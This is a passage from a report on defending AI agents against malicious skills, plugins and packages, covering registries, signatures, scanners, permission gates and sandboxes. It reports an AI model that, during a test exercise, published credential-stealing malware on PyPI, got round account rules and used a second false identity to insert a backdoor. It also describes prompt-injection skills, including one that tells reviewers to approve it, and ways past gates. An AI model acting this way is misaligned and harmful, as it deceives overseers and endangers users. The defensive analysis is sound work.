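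AIR calls this kind of takeover SkillJacking and gives much larger figures. It reported in September that SkillJacking had affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents. These are the company's own counts and are not directly comparable with those in the academic study, which counted downloads of vulnerable skills, not agents.

Checking the received code against a pin, or its signature against the original maintainer's key, would keep out the stranger's code. Registries can also remove the problem by storing their own copies, as ClawHub does. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended this to both sites.

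npm's trusted publishing had a related flaw until October 2, 2026, because it identified an authorised repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. Exploiting it required no stolen credentials. Presumably, anyone who acquired an abandoned name could have set up a workflow that npm accepted as the original, and the provenance would also have shown the expected name. Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total, though these figures give little indication of how many were attacked. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw almost four months after Bloom reported it. Sigstore's certificates for GitHub builds contain the permanent ID as well as the name, so a verifier can check both.

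### What registries ask of publishers

Most registries tie a component to an account but do not require the publisher to sign it. The table shows the skill sites' rules as of early 2026 and those of the official MCP registry, a catalogue of MCP servers, as of its preview in late 2025.

| Registry | What a publisher has to show | Where the installed copy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | A GitHub account at least a week old | ClawHub |
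| SkillsDirectory | A GitHub account | GitHub, if the user installs with the command-line tool |
| Skills.sh | Nothing | GitHub |
| MCP registry | Control of the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name | Usually a package registry such as npm |
| npm | An npm account or an authorised workflow | npm |

Skills.sh lists a skill when somebody installs it using the site's tool with usage reporting on. ClawHub required neither code signing nor a security review when Snyk examined it in early 2026. The MCP registry stores descriptions of servers and pointers to their packages, and publishers must prove that they control a server's name, but not its code. npm signs each package itself, so users can detect changes made after the upload, but provenance from the publisher is optional. The Agent Skills format has no signature field, so NVIDIA supplies the signature in an extra file.

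Mandatory signatures would make it harder to impersonate a known publisher. They would do much less about publishers whom nobody knows.

### Unknown publishers

In August 2026, the security company Zenity described attackers who copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads of one family of these copies, though attackers can inflate such counts. One malicious skill removed Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and installed an imitation without telling the user, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names, apparently reserved for later attacks. GitHub and Vercel, the company behind Skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure.

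If the attackers had signed their copies, both the harmless first version and the harmful update would have had valid signatures. Pinning the first version would have blocked the update. Checking for the original author's signature would have exposed the copy on the first day, but only to users who knew who that author was.

A package's publisher can now be an AI. In its September 2026 assessment of several security incidents, Anthropic describes how its model Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The model was working on an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. It read that someone at the company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, so it published a package under that name with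 code to collect credentials.

The model chose this plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions, but PyPI's account rules kept it from publishing anything until about action 1,400. It tried many email providers, searched for a phone number it could use, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one before it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors who test new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

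Anthropic judged the model's behaviour misaligned. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. For a registry, the model's motives matter less than the working account it obtained. A signature would not have exposed it either, since a program can create a key as easily as a person can. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports another case in which the same model spent 34 hours trying to insert a backdoor into a project's code and used a second false identity when challenged. Requiring two people to approve each change therefore protects a project less than it appears to, because one agent may control both accounts.

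### Old versions and missing updates

A release's signature remains valid after the release becomes outdated. An attacker who controls the download server can therefore offer an old version with a known security flaw, and it will pass the signature check. The GitHub Advisory Database lists a flaw that allowed this kind of attack in slsa-verifier, a tool for checking SLSA provenance. An attacker could have used it to make package managers install authentic but older npm packages with known vulnerabilities. Version 2.4.1 fixed the flaw.

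The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, addresses this with four kinds of signed file.

| File | What it contains | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for all four files, and how many signatures each file needs | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each component | Altered components |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets files | Combinations of old and new lists |
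| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an early expiry date | Withheld updates |

The updater stores the highest version numbers it has seen. If it has already accepted snapshot 41, it will reject snapshot 40, even though the signature on 40 is valid. If an attacker keeps serving snapshot 41 to hide a fix in snapshot 42, the timestamp will expire, often within a day or so, and the updater will report that it has no current information. A publisher can still withdraw a bad release by signing a new list that names the older file.

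TUF also limits the damage from a single stolen key. The timestamp key has to be on a server because it signs so often, but several people can keep the root keys offline. Replacing the root file requires enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones.

None of this would have stopped the TanStack packages. They were the newest versions, and they came through the authorised release process.

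### Updating the agent program

Harness updates need the same checks as skills. These matter more for the harness because it carries out most of the other checks. Its vendor should sign each release, and the updater should verify the signature with a trust anchor that no skill can change. The updater also needs protection against attackers who supply old versions or withhold new ones, which would let them keep exploiting known flaws.

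Plugin4Shell, the fault that made pins ineffective in four coding agents, shows why it is hard to choose between automatic updates and pins. The repair came as an update to the agent, so a firm that had pinned Claude Code to an earlier version would have kept the flaw. But automatic updates also exposed the agent's plugins. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, as Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*.

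Agents also install far more packages than anyone is likely to review by hand. Adebayo cites Bloom's measurement of about 70 a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines.

A common compromise is to wait some days before installing a new release, which gives security companies time to examine it. A one-day delay would have been enough to avoid the Mythos 5 package, but it would not have helped against TrojanPony, which had been spreading for about five months when AIR exposed it. Waiting is also risky when attackers are already using the flaw that an update fixes.

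The invoice agent's program comes from one known vendor and may need urgent repairs, so it should update automatically, with checks on both the signature and the age of the release. The PDF skill can stay pinned until somebody has read the new version. Letting the skill's publisher mark updates as urgent so that they skip this review would be risky, because an attacker who took over the publisher's account would mark a malicious update as urgent.

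## Checking what a component does

Someone reviewing a new version of the PDF skill wants to know what it will do on the bookkeeper's machine. Hashes and signatures don't show this, so the reviewer has to study the skill's contents or run it and watch what it does. Automated tools exist for both.

Many of these tools test for behavioural conformance, meaning that a component does what it declares and nothing else. A conforming component can still be harmful. For example, a skill could state openly that it sends a copy of every invoice to its publisher for "quality research". It would pass the test, but most firms would not want it. Conversely, a skill that saves a temporary file without declaring it would fail the test but do no harm. Conformance is easier to check automatically because a program can compare the skill with its declaration. Judging harm also requires knowing what the firm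 allows, such as whether invoices may be sent outside it.

### Comparing the declaration with the contents

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, treat conformance as a comparison of two sets. D contains the abilities that a skill declares in its description and its manifest, the file that lists its contents and the permissions it needs. A contains the abilities that its code and instructions actually use. Two differences between the sets matter:

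- A \ D, the abilities in A but not in D, which the skill uses without declaring them.
- D \ A, the abilities in D but not in A, which are permissions the skill requests and never uses.

A skill conforms if both differences are empty. The abilities come from a fixed list of 29 in seven groups: network access, files, running programs, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs, often including passwords for online services), encoding, credentials, and instructions that steer the agent, including orders to hide something from the user. An ability not on the list can't appear in either set.

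Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV) fills D by using an ordinary program to read the structured fields and a language model to read the free text. It fills A by using programs to analyse the code and a language model to read the instructions. The model has to support each ability with a quotation from the skill, and BIV discards the claim if the quotation isn't in the skill, which happened with 5.7% of claims. This catches invented evidence, but the model can still misread a genuine sentence.

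In Python scripts, BIV also follows data through the program, for example from a file through an encoding step to a network connection. In JavaScript and shell scripts, it only searches for known patterns within one file, so it misses a chain of steps split across two files.

Suppose the publisher of the invoice agent's PDF skill says it reads PDF invoices and saves the amounts in a table. The publisher copied the manifest from another skill, so the manifest also requests permission to delete files. The script does what the publisher says, but when an invoice is a scanned image, it also encodes the image as text characters and sends it to a text-recognition service.

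| Ability | In D | In A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the invoice folder | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Write files | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Delete files | Yes | No | Unused permission |
| Encode data | No | Yes | Undeclared ability |
| Send data over the web | No | Yes | Undeclared ability |

The most serious problem is that the component sends invoices off the bookkeeper's machine without her knowledge. The unused permission to delete files does no harm today, but a later version could use it without requesting a new permission.

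The publisher can correct both problems by editing only the declaration. The skill would then conform but still send the same invoices to the same server. BIV can't show whether that server is trustworthy, because it records that data leave the machine but not where they go. An attacker can also make A \ D empty by declaring every permission on the list, so a long declaration doesn't show that a skill is safe.

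### Deviations in a public registry

Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills they collected from the OpenClaw registry in early 2026. It found 250,706 deviations, which are abilities in one set but not the other. Their main result is that 80.0% of skills had at least one deviation, but a footnote gives 91.0%. The 80.0% figure counts skill names instead of individual skills and leaves out deviations that a clustering program could not assign to a group, so 91.0% is the better estimate of how many skills fail the test.

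Most of these failures probably come from carelessness. Wu and colleagues classified 163,754 deviations by likely intent, using 15 fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. They attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The oversight group includes 8,004 deviations that the classifier labeled ambiguous, but without them the split is still 80.1% to 19.9%.

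The adversarial share was 10% for undeclared file access, 56% for undeclared use of credentials, and 96% for undeclared instructions that steer the agent. The last figure is less informative than it looks, because the first of the 15 rules labels every such instruction as hijacking.

Two people also checked 150 deviations without seeing the classifier's output. Both reached a definite answer on 122 of them, and the evidence supported the claimed ability in between 88% and 98% of those. They did not check the intent labels, so it is unknown how much of the 18.9% that the classifier labeled hostile was actually hostile.

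Wu and colleagues suggest that registries should ask most publishers to correct their documentation, and should require security reviews only for the 5.0% of skills in which BIV found several steps of an attack, such as reading a password and then sending it away. That would still mean reviewing 2,490 skills.

### Using the comparison to detect malware

Wu and colleagues also built a malware detector from BIV. A language model receives the skill together with BIV's evidence and labels the skill safe or malicious. A fixed rule overrides a "safe" label if the evidence includes certain dangerous combinations.

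One presentation-editing skill shows why the rule was added. The skill declared only file access, but one line in a 38-kilobyte script contained an encoded command that gave an outsider control of the machine. The model labelled the skill safe with a confidence of 0.82, and the rule overrode that label.

The detector reached an F1 score of 0.949 on 906 skills, of which 404 were malicious. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious skills that the detector flags:

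F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision was 0.972 and recall was 0.928. For comparison, Wu and colleagues had the same language model audit each skill in a single pass without BIV's evidence.

| Group of skills | Malicious skills BIV caught | Malicious skills the single pass caught | Harmless skills BIV flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-Inject, generated attacks | 155 of 160 | 138 of 160 | 1 of 42 |
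| SkillJect, generated attacks | 192 of 200 | 126 of 200 | 0 of 50 |
| Malware from public registries | 28 of 44 | 14 of 44 | 10 of 410 |

BIV's evidence helped in every group. But the overall score comes mostly from attacks that Wu and colleagues generated themselves with published methods, and BIV missed more than a third of the real malware. The real samples are also few. They come from the 157 malicious skills listed in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Only 56 could still be retrieved, and Wu and colleagues dropped 12 of these because neither running nor reading them revealed anything malicious. Even a carefully compiled list of malware may therefore contain a fair number of mistakes.

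The fixed rule can also flag harmless components. Code that encodes data and then sends it counts as critical, so the rule would probably flag the invoice agent's PDF skill even if the text-recognition service were trustworthy.

### Harmful instructions without harmful code

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal classified 6,637 of them as malicious, and 62% of those, about 4,100, contained no malicious code. Instead, their documentation contained harmful instructions in plain language. A scanner that looks only for harmful code can pass such a skill.

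Only 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%, concealed the instruction from human readers. In the rest, anyone who read all the files could have seen it, although it might have looked routine. VirusTotal's own analysis determined which skills counted as malicious, so the figures leave out any attacks it failed to recognise.

Instructions are hard to judge because the same words can be innocent or harmful. "Send a copy of each invoice to the archive address" is ordinary bookkeeping if the address belongs to the firm, but theft if it belongs to a stranger. A language model can consider more of the context than a search for suspicious phrases can, but the skill's author wrote the text the model reads and can try to use it to influence the model's judgment. One skill in VirusTotal's collection ended with an instruction for automated reviewers to approve it.

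Scanners can also miss ordinary malware. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a copy from the TrojanPony campaign was still on Skills.sh in November 2026 after passing three security scans. A scan of a skill's folder also can't cover content outside it, such as the web page that AIR's test skill linked to.

### Running the skill and recording what happens

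A reviewer can also run the skill on an isolated test machine and have the operating system record which files it opens and which servers it contacts. The operating system can record these because a program has to make a request to it, called a system call, to open a file or a connection. If the agent runs `python3 scripts/read_pdf.py`, the agent's own log contains that command and its output, but not what the script opened or contacted.

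Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, present a tool that gives an agent a normal task in a virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts. It distinguishes obligations from prohibitions. An obligation is something the run should include, such as using the skill's own validation script, and AgentSpy can only establish at the end that it didn't happen. A single system call is enough to violate a prohibition. AgentSpy's security rules prohibit four kinds of action:

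- reading passwords, private keys and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's working folder
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges
- contacting servers that are not on the task's list

The PDF skill would break the last rule by contacting the text-recognition service, unless that service was on the list. The alert would identify the server, which BIV's result does not.

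Bühler and colleagues tested the rules with five attacks: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. For each attack, they ran a task five times with an instruction to run the malicious script and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of these 18 attacks and raised no alert in the 32 runs in which the agent did not carry out the attack.

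All four misses involved the backdoor, which added a second upload address to a Git project's settings so that a later upload could send the project's code to the attacker. The change stayed inside the working folder, and the agent uploaded nothing during the test. None of the general rules covered this change, because adding an address is normal in many projects.

The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 32 runs the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, and the runs came from only five tasks. Rules about recorded behaviour can flag ordinary software for unexpected reasons. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) describes a draft rule meant to expose fake Windows system programs by checking which program had started them. It matched 19 of 43 clean files because the test machines had recorded a genuine system program as being started by an unexpected one. VirusTotal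 removed the genuine program from the rule.

### Dormant behaviour

In seven runs of the AgentSpy test, the agent did not carry out the planted attack, so AgentSpy correctly raised no alert, even though the skill was just as malicious as in the other runs. A clean recording is evidence about only that run, and the agent may act differently in the next, even on the same task. For one of the models that Bühler and colleagues tested, repeated runs of a task had an average similarity of only 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the same commands, files and servers in the same proportions.

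An attacker can also make the harmful behaviour wait for a condition, such as a date or a particular supplier. If the condition holds for a share q of invoices, then n randomly chosen test invoices will all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If one invoice in a thousand meets the condition, a test with 50 invoices has a 95% chance of missing it. The reviewer would need about 3,000 invoices for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If the condition is a date next spring, more invoices won't help.

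Sometimes the test machine lacks something that the malware needs. In October 2026 VirusTotal described a Mac password stealer that installs a second program. The second program stops in under a second when run by itself, because it depends on files that the first one leaves behind. Testers can make test machines somewhat more realistic. SkillDetonate, another tool that Bühler and colleagues discuss, shows the agent placeholders instead of the real contents of sensitive files and reports a leak if data derived from the placeholders goes to an untrusted server.

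Reading the code can reveal dormant behaviour because the file still contains lines that have never run. Running it can reveal what disguised code does, which BIV may miss because it doesn't run the code. A careful reviewer would use both methods, but could still miss code that an attacker has both disguised and set to run later.

### False alarms when malware is rare

A scanner's benchmark score doesn't show how many of its warnings will be right in a registry, where malicious skills are much rarer than in the benchmark. Suppose 1% of a registry's 50,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 475 malicious skills and 2,475 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its warnings would be right.

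| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 2,475 | 2,950 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 47,025 | 47,050 |
| All skills | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Only 475 of the 2,950 warnings are right, or 16%. The scanner handles both kinds of skill equally well, but there are 99 harmless skills for every malicious one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the warnings. If p is the share of malicious skills, r the share of them that the scanner catches and f the share of harmless skills that it flags, then

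share of warnings that are right = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

In this example, f would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the warnings to be right. At 15 minutes per warning, one person would need about 18 working weeks to check all 2,950.

Running a second scanner with the same error rates on the flagged skills would raise the share of correct warnings to 78% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. However, the two scanners together would miss 49 malicious skills instead of 25. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because scanners tend to wrongly flag the same harmless skills, such as those that handle passwords for legitimate reasons.

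Nobody knows the true share of malicious skills. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET classified more than 3,000 of about 900,000 skills as malicious and about 25,000 more as suspicious. The other estimates are higher.

| Source | Malicious skills | Share | Basis |
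|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | Confirmed cases |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | Over 3,000 of about 900,000 | 0.3% | The company's analysis |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | Confirmed by hand |
| Wu and colleagues | 4,397 of 49,943 | 8.8% | Predicted by a classifier |
| VirusTotal | 6,637 of 35,878 | 18.5% | Skills that people had submitted |

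The last two shares are poor estimates for a whole registry. Wu and colleagues did not confirm their predictions by running the skills, and people may be more likely to submit skills they already distrust to VirusTotal. A share between 0.1% and 2% seems more plausible.

BIV's results on real malware show how much the reliability of its warnings depends on the share of skills that are malicious. If it catches 28 in 44 malicious skills and wrongly flags 10 in 410 harmless ones, then in a registry of 50,000 skills with 1% malicious, it would find 318, miss 182 and raise about 1,200 false alarms. About 21% of its warnings would be right, or 4% if malicious skills were only as common as Liu and colleagues measured. Its benchmark precision of 0.972 came from a collection in which almost half of the skills were malicious.

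A scanner with many false alarms can still be useful for deciding what to review first, but automatically blocking every skill it flags is harder to justify. In the example where 1% of skills are malicious, about one in six flagged skills is malicious, compared with one in 1,900 unflagged skills.

### Rice's theorem and the cost of refusal

Better scanners would make fewer mistakes, but none can be perfect. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

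No scanner can determine, for every script, whether it will ever send out the bookkeeper's passwords. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P that only calculates and never uses the network will finish. The scanner would just need to check a script that runs P and then sends the passwords, because that script sends them if and only if P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

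Despite the theorem, a scanner can be right about most scripts that people write, and a PDF reader is usually simple enough to analyse. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a scanner could in principle check every possible state, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

The standard reply is that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. It can accept only the programs it can prove safe, even if that means refusing some safe ones. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the core of the operating system. Linux examines the paths a program could take and loads it only if it can establish that the program will finish and use only permitted memory. Programmers put up with refusals of safe programs because they can usually rewrite them in a simpler form.

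A registry could treat scripts the same way. For example, it could refuse scripts that assemble new code while running, which would have excluded the presentation skill with the encoded command. Wu and colleagues mention SkillFortify, a system that provides mathematical guarantees of this kind for fewer abilities than BIV covers.

Refusing every component that can't be proved safe is much less practical when the component is prose. A proof can cover every run of a script because programming languages have exact rules, but an instruction such as "Save a backup in the usual place" has no exact meaning. The agent's response depends on the model, the agent's notes and everything else in the context, so no checker can prove that the instruction will never lead to an upload. A checker that accepted only what it could prove safe would have to refuse nearly every skill, since every skill contains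 instructions. More than half of the ClawHub skills that Li and colleagues collected contained only instructions.

Less strict rules would also exclude many components. A registry that required full conformance would have refused 91% of the skills in Wu and colleagues' collection, though many publishers could presumably have corrected their declarations. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes a small firm that ran NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector on the 53 skills it already used. The scanner recommended against installing 15 of them, almost all official plugins from the vendors of the firm's tools. The firm used only the scanner's fixed patterns, without a language model, so a fuller scan might have done better.

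A registry can avoid part of the problem by requiring each skill to list the commands and servers it needs, without trying to prove anything about the skill's prose. The harness then blocks everything else, however the model interprets the instructions. For the PDF skill, the list would contain one script and, if the bookkeeper agrees, the address of the text-recognition service.

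## Limiting what a loaded component may do

A list of allowed commands and servers protects the bookkeeper only if a program enforces it while the PDF skill runs. Security engineers call this access control. For every request, a program checks whether the requester may perform that action on the file, account or service. The usual goal is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires.

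Least privilege limits the damage from a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder and let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose the file with the billing records, which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote it.

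An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because any text it reads can contain a request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity.

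### Why a skill gets all of the agent's authority

A phone can allow one app to use the camera and deny another because each app has its own identity. A skill usually has none, so its scripts run under the bookkeeper's account, and when its instructions lead the model to ask for a file, the harness receives only a request from the agent. The harness therefore applies the agent's permissions, which have to cover every task the agent performs. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives the example of a calculator plugin that waits for a certain prompt and then acts with the agent's privileges.

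Asking the model to limit itself doesn't work reliably. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios, none involving an attack, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of 27 models with planted text that presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the most capable ones in 18.9%. One of the most capable models never attempted it, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Still, few owners would accept a rate near 18.9% for payments.

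Dehghantanha therefore treats the model's output as untrusted code, which something else has to check before it runs. The rules for that check also have to come from outside the model. If the model kept the list of approved bank accounts, an invoice that caused it to pay a stranger could also cause it to add the stranger to the list. Where possible, withholding a credential from the agent altogether is safer still. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

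### Permission manifests

A skill's manifest, with its list of required permissions, becomes a real limit when the harness refuses everything else. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a small vocabulary for such lists, in which most entries combine an action with a target. For the PDF skill, the decisions would be:

| Action | Target | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | The invoice folder | Yes |
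| Start a program | The skill's own script | Yes |
| Write files, with a way to undo it | One output folder | Yes |
| Connect to a server | The text-recognition service | For scanned invoices, if the bookkeeper agrees |
| Delete or overwrite files for good | None | No |
| Send messages | None | No |
| Make payments | None | No |

The publisher writes the manifest, so the user or the registry has to remove any excessive permissions. The manifest also has to cover everything the skill might ever do. For example, a skill that needs only this morning's invoice gets permission to read the whole folder, including last year's invoices. *SkillScope* therefore ties a skill's permissions to the user's current task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies least privilege to the values in each call, the amount of data a tool returns and the authority an agent passes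 on to its helpers.

### Checking the values in each call

Most software for building agents lets developers choose which tools an agent can use, but this doesn't determine whether a particular call is allowed. An agent with a refund tool can fill in any amount and any account, and a thief's account number will pass a format check just as a supplier's will. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. By default, none of them checked whether the values in a call were authorised, although developers can add such a check.

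Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, runs between the model and the tools and uses no language model. It allows a call only if it passes every test that applies:

- The tool is on the owner's list.
- Restricted values, such as account numbers, are on their own lists.
- Any amount of money is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- An action that must not happen twice comes with a key that exposes repeats.

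An error counts as a refusal. The wording specifies finite numbers because of a bug in an earlier version, which checked only whether the amount was above the ceiling. That comparison is always false for NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computing, so a payment of NaN passed.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. It refused none of 10 harmless calls, but the sample is so small that the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26%. In everyday use, the invoice agent can't pay a new supplier until somebody adds the supplier's account to the list.

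An action can fall outside the agent's task even when its values are correct. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may be allowed, but the payment would commit the firm to a contract nobody asked the agent to sign.

### Progent: a policy for each task

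A fixed list has to allow whatever any task might need. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a narrower policy for each task. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to enter this week's invoices from a supplier called Miller, the policy might be, in simplified form:

```
allow  read_file  when path matches "invoices/miller/.*"
allow  add_entry  when supplier = "Miller" and amount <= 5000
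forbid send_email
```

Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks every call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent normally receives an error message with the reason and can try another way to complete the task.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such rules are easy to get wrong. The first rule above is flawed because its pattern `.*` matches any characters, including `../../`, which means "go up two folders". The path `invoices/miller/../../passwords.txt` therefore passes unless the gate works out the real location before applying the rule.

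Sometimes a task needs more than its policy allows, for example when an invoice refers to a separate price list. The language model can then propose a new policy, but it may have just read an attacker's text. Progent therefore compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy, P′, must allow nothing that the old policy, P, did not. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, compares the two. Any wider policy needs approval, and the owner decides whether that comes from a person or from a fixed setting. In the tests, 6% of the updates widened the policy.

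Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted instructions. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which includes banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB (Agent Security Bench). They report that the agents completed about as many tasks as without Progent, but they show this in charts without exact figures. The same tool is often both necessary and dangerous, depending on the values passed to it. With an older defence that removes whole tools before the task starts, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded than with Progent.

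In the main tests, every wider policy was approved automatically to imitate a careless user, so the comparison of policies contributed nothing to these results. The tests measured how well the language model writes policies. The first policy alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, and a security-conscious human approver cut it to zero. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%, so newer models may gain less from it.

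Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer a travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, on the grounds that even a person couldn't recognise them. An inflated amount on a real supplier's invoice poses much the same problem, because the policy permits entering that amount.

CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), is stricter about updates. It sets a ceiling on a coding agent's authority before the agent reads any of the project's files, so hostile text in those files cannot influence the ceiling. Helper agents can receive only part of the agent's authority. Presumably, the ceiling may be too low for tasks whose needs become clear only from the files.

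### MiniScope: the smallest sufficient permissions

Online services such as Gmail already divide access into scopes, which are named bundles of actions that a user can grant to an outside program. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of scopes sufficient for each task. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope asks the user for any missing scopes. It then checks every call and adds the user's real credentials only to calls that pass, so the agent never holds the credentials.

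Choosing the smallest scope for each action separately doesn't always give the best result. Suppose a plan needs actions a and b. One scope covers a and three other actions, another covers b and three others, and a third covers a, b and four others. Choosing separately gives the first two scopes, which allow eight actions, while the third alone allows six. MiniScope finds the best combination with integer programming, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices:

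minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one chosen scope for every action in the plan

Here x(v) is 1 if the solution includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of actions that v allows. Counting actions is a crude measure, because deleting all mail counts no more than listing folders. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. If two sets tie, MiniScope may pick the more dangerous one.

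Zhu and colleagues also applied the calculation to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. In late 2025, when the study was done, six of these connectors requested more access than they needed.

| Connector | Actions its scopes allowed | Actions under the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
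| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT presented its Gmail connector as read-only, but the scopes also allowed it to change and delete emails.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took, not counting the time users spent on confirmations. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure what share of attacks it stops. By design, it can't stop an attack that stays within scopes the user has already granted. For example, if the bookkeeper has chosen "Always allow" for sending email, a planted instruction to send an email won't trigger a prompt.

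### Sandboxes

A gate checks a tool call before it runs but relies on the tool to do only what the call describes. Qu and colleagues criticise Progent and similar systems for this assumption. A rule can allow the agent to run `read_pdf.py` on one invoice, but the script can then open the browser's saved passwords without making another tool call, so restricting the script itself requires a sandbox.

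In a sandbox, the operating system would let the PDF script read the invoice folder and write to one output folder, and would hide the bookkeeper's other documents. The script's network connections would either fail or go through a filter that allows only listed servers. These limits would also apply to any program the script started, and they would hold whatever the script contained, including code that no scanner recognised.

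The sandbox has to cover the agent's command line as well as the skill's script. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. For example, a rule against using the email tool achieves little if the agent can upload the same file with one command. A list of allowed servers doesn't fully prevent data theft either, because many people can have accounts on the same server. If the list includes a popular file-sharing site, an attacker can have the script upload invoices to the attacker's account there. Some sandboxes also don't enforce the limits in their settings, as Snyk showed in a demonstration cited by Qu and colleagues.

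OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks a sandbox stops or how many tasks it breaks. The tasks most likely to break are those that need something nobody listed, such as a library the script has to download. A sandbox also cannot replace the gate, because the operating system cannot distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a thief when both are encrypted connections to the same bank.

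### How two ordinary permissions allow a leak

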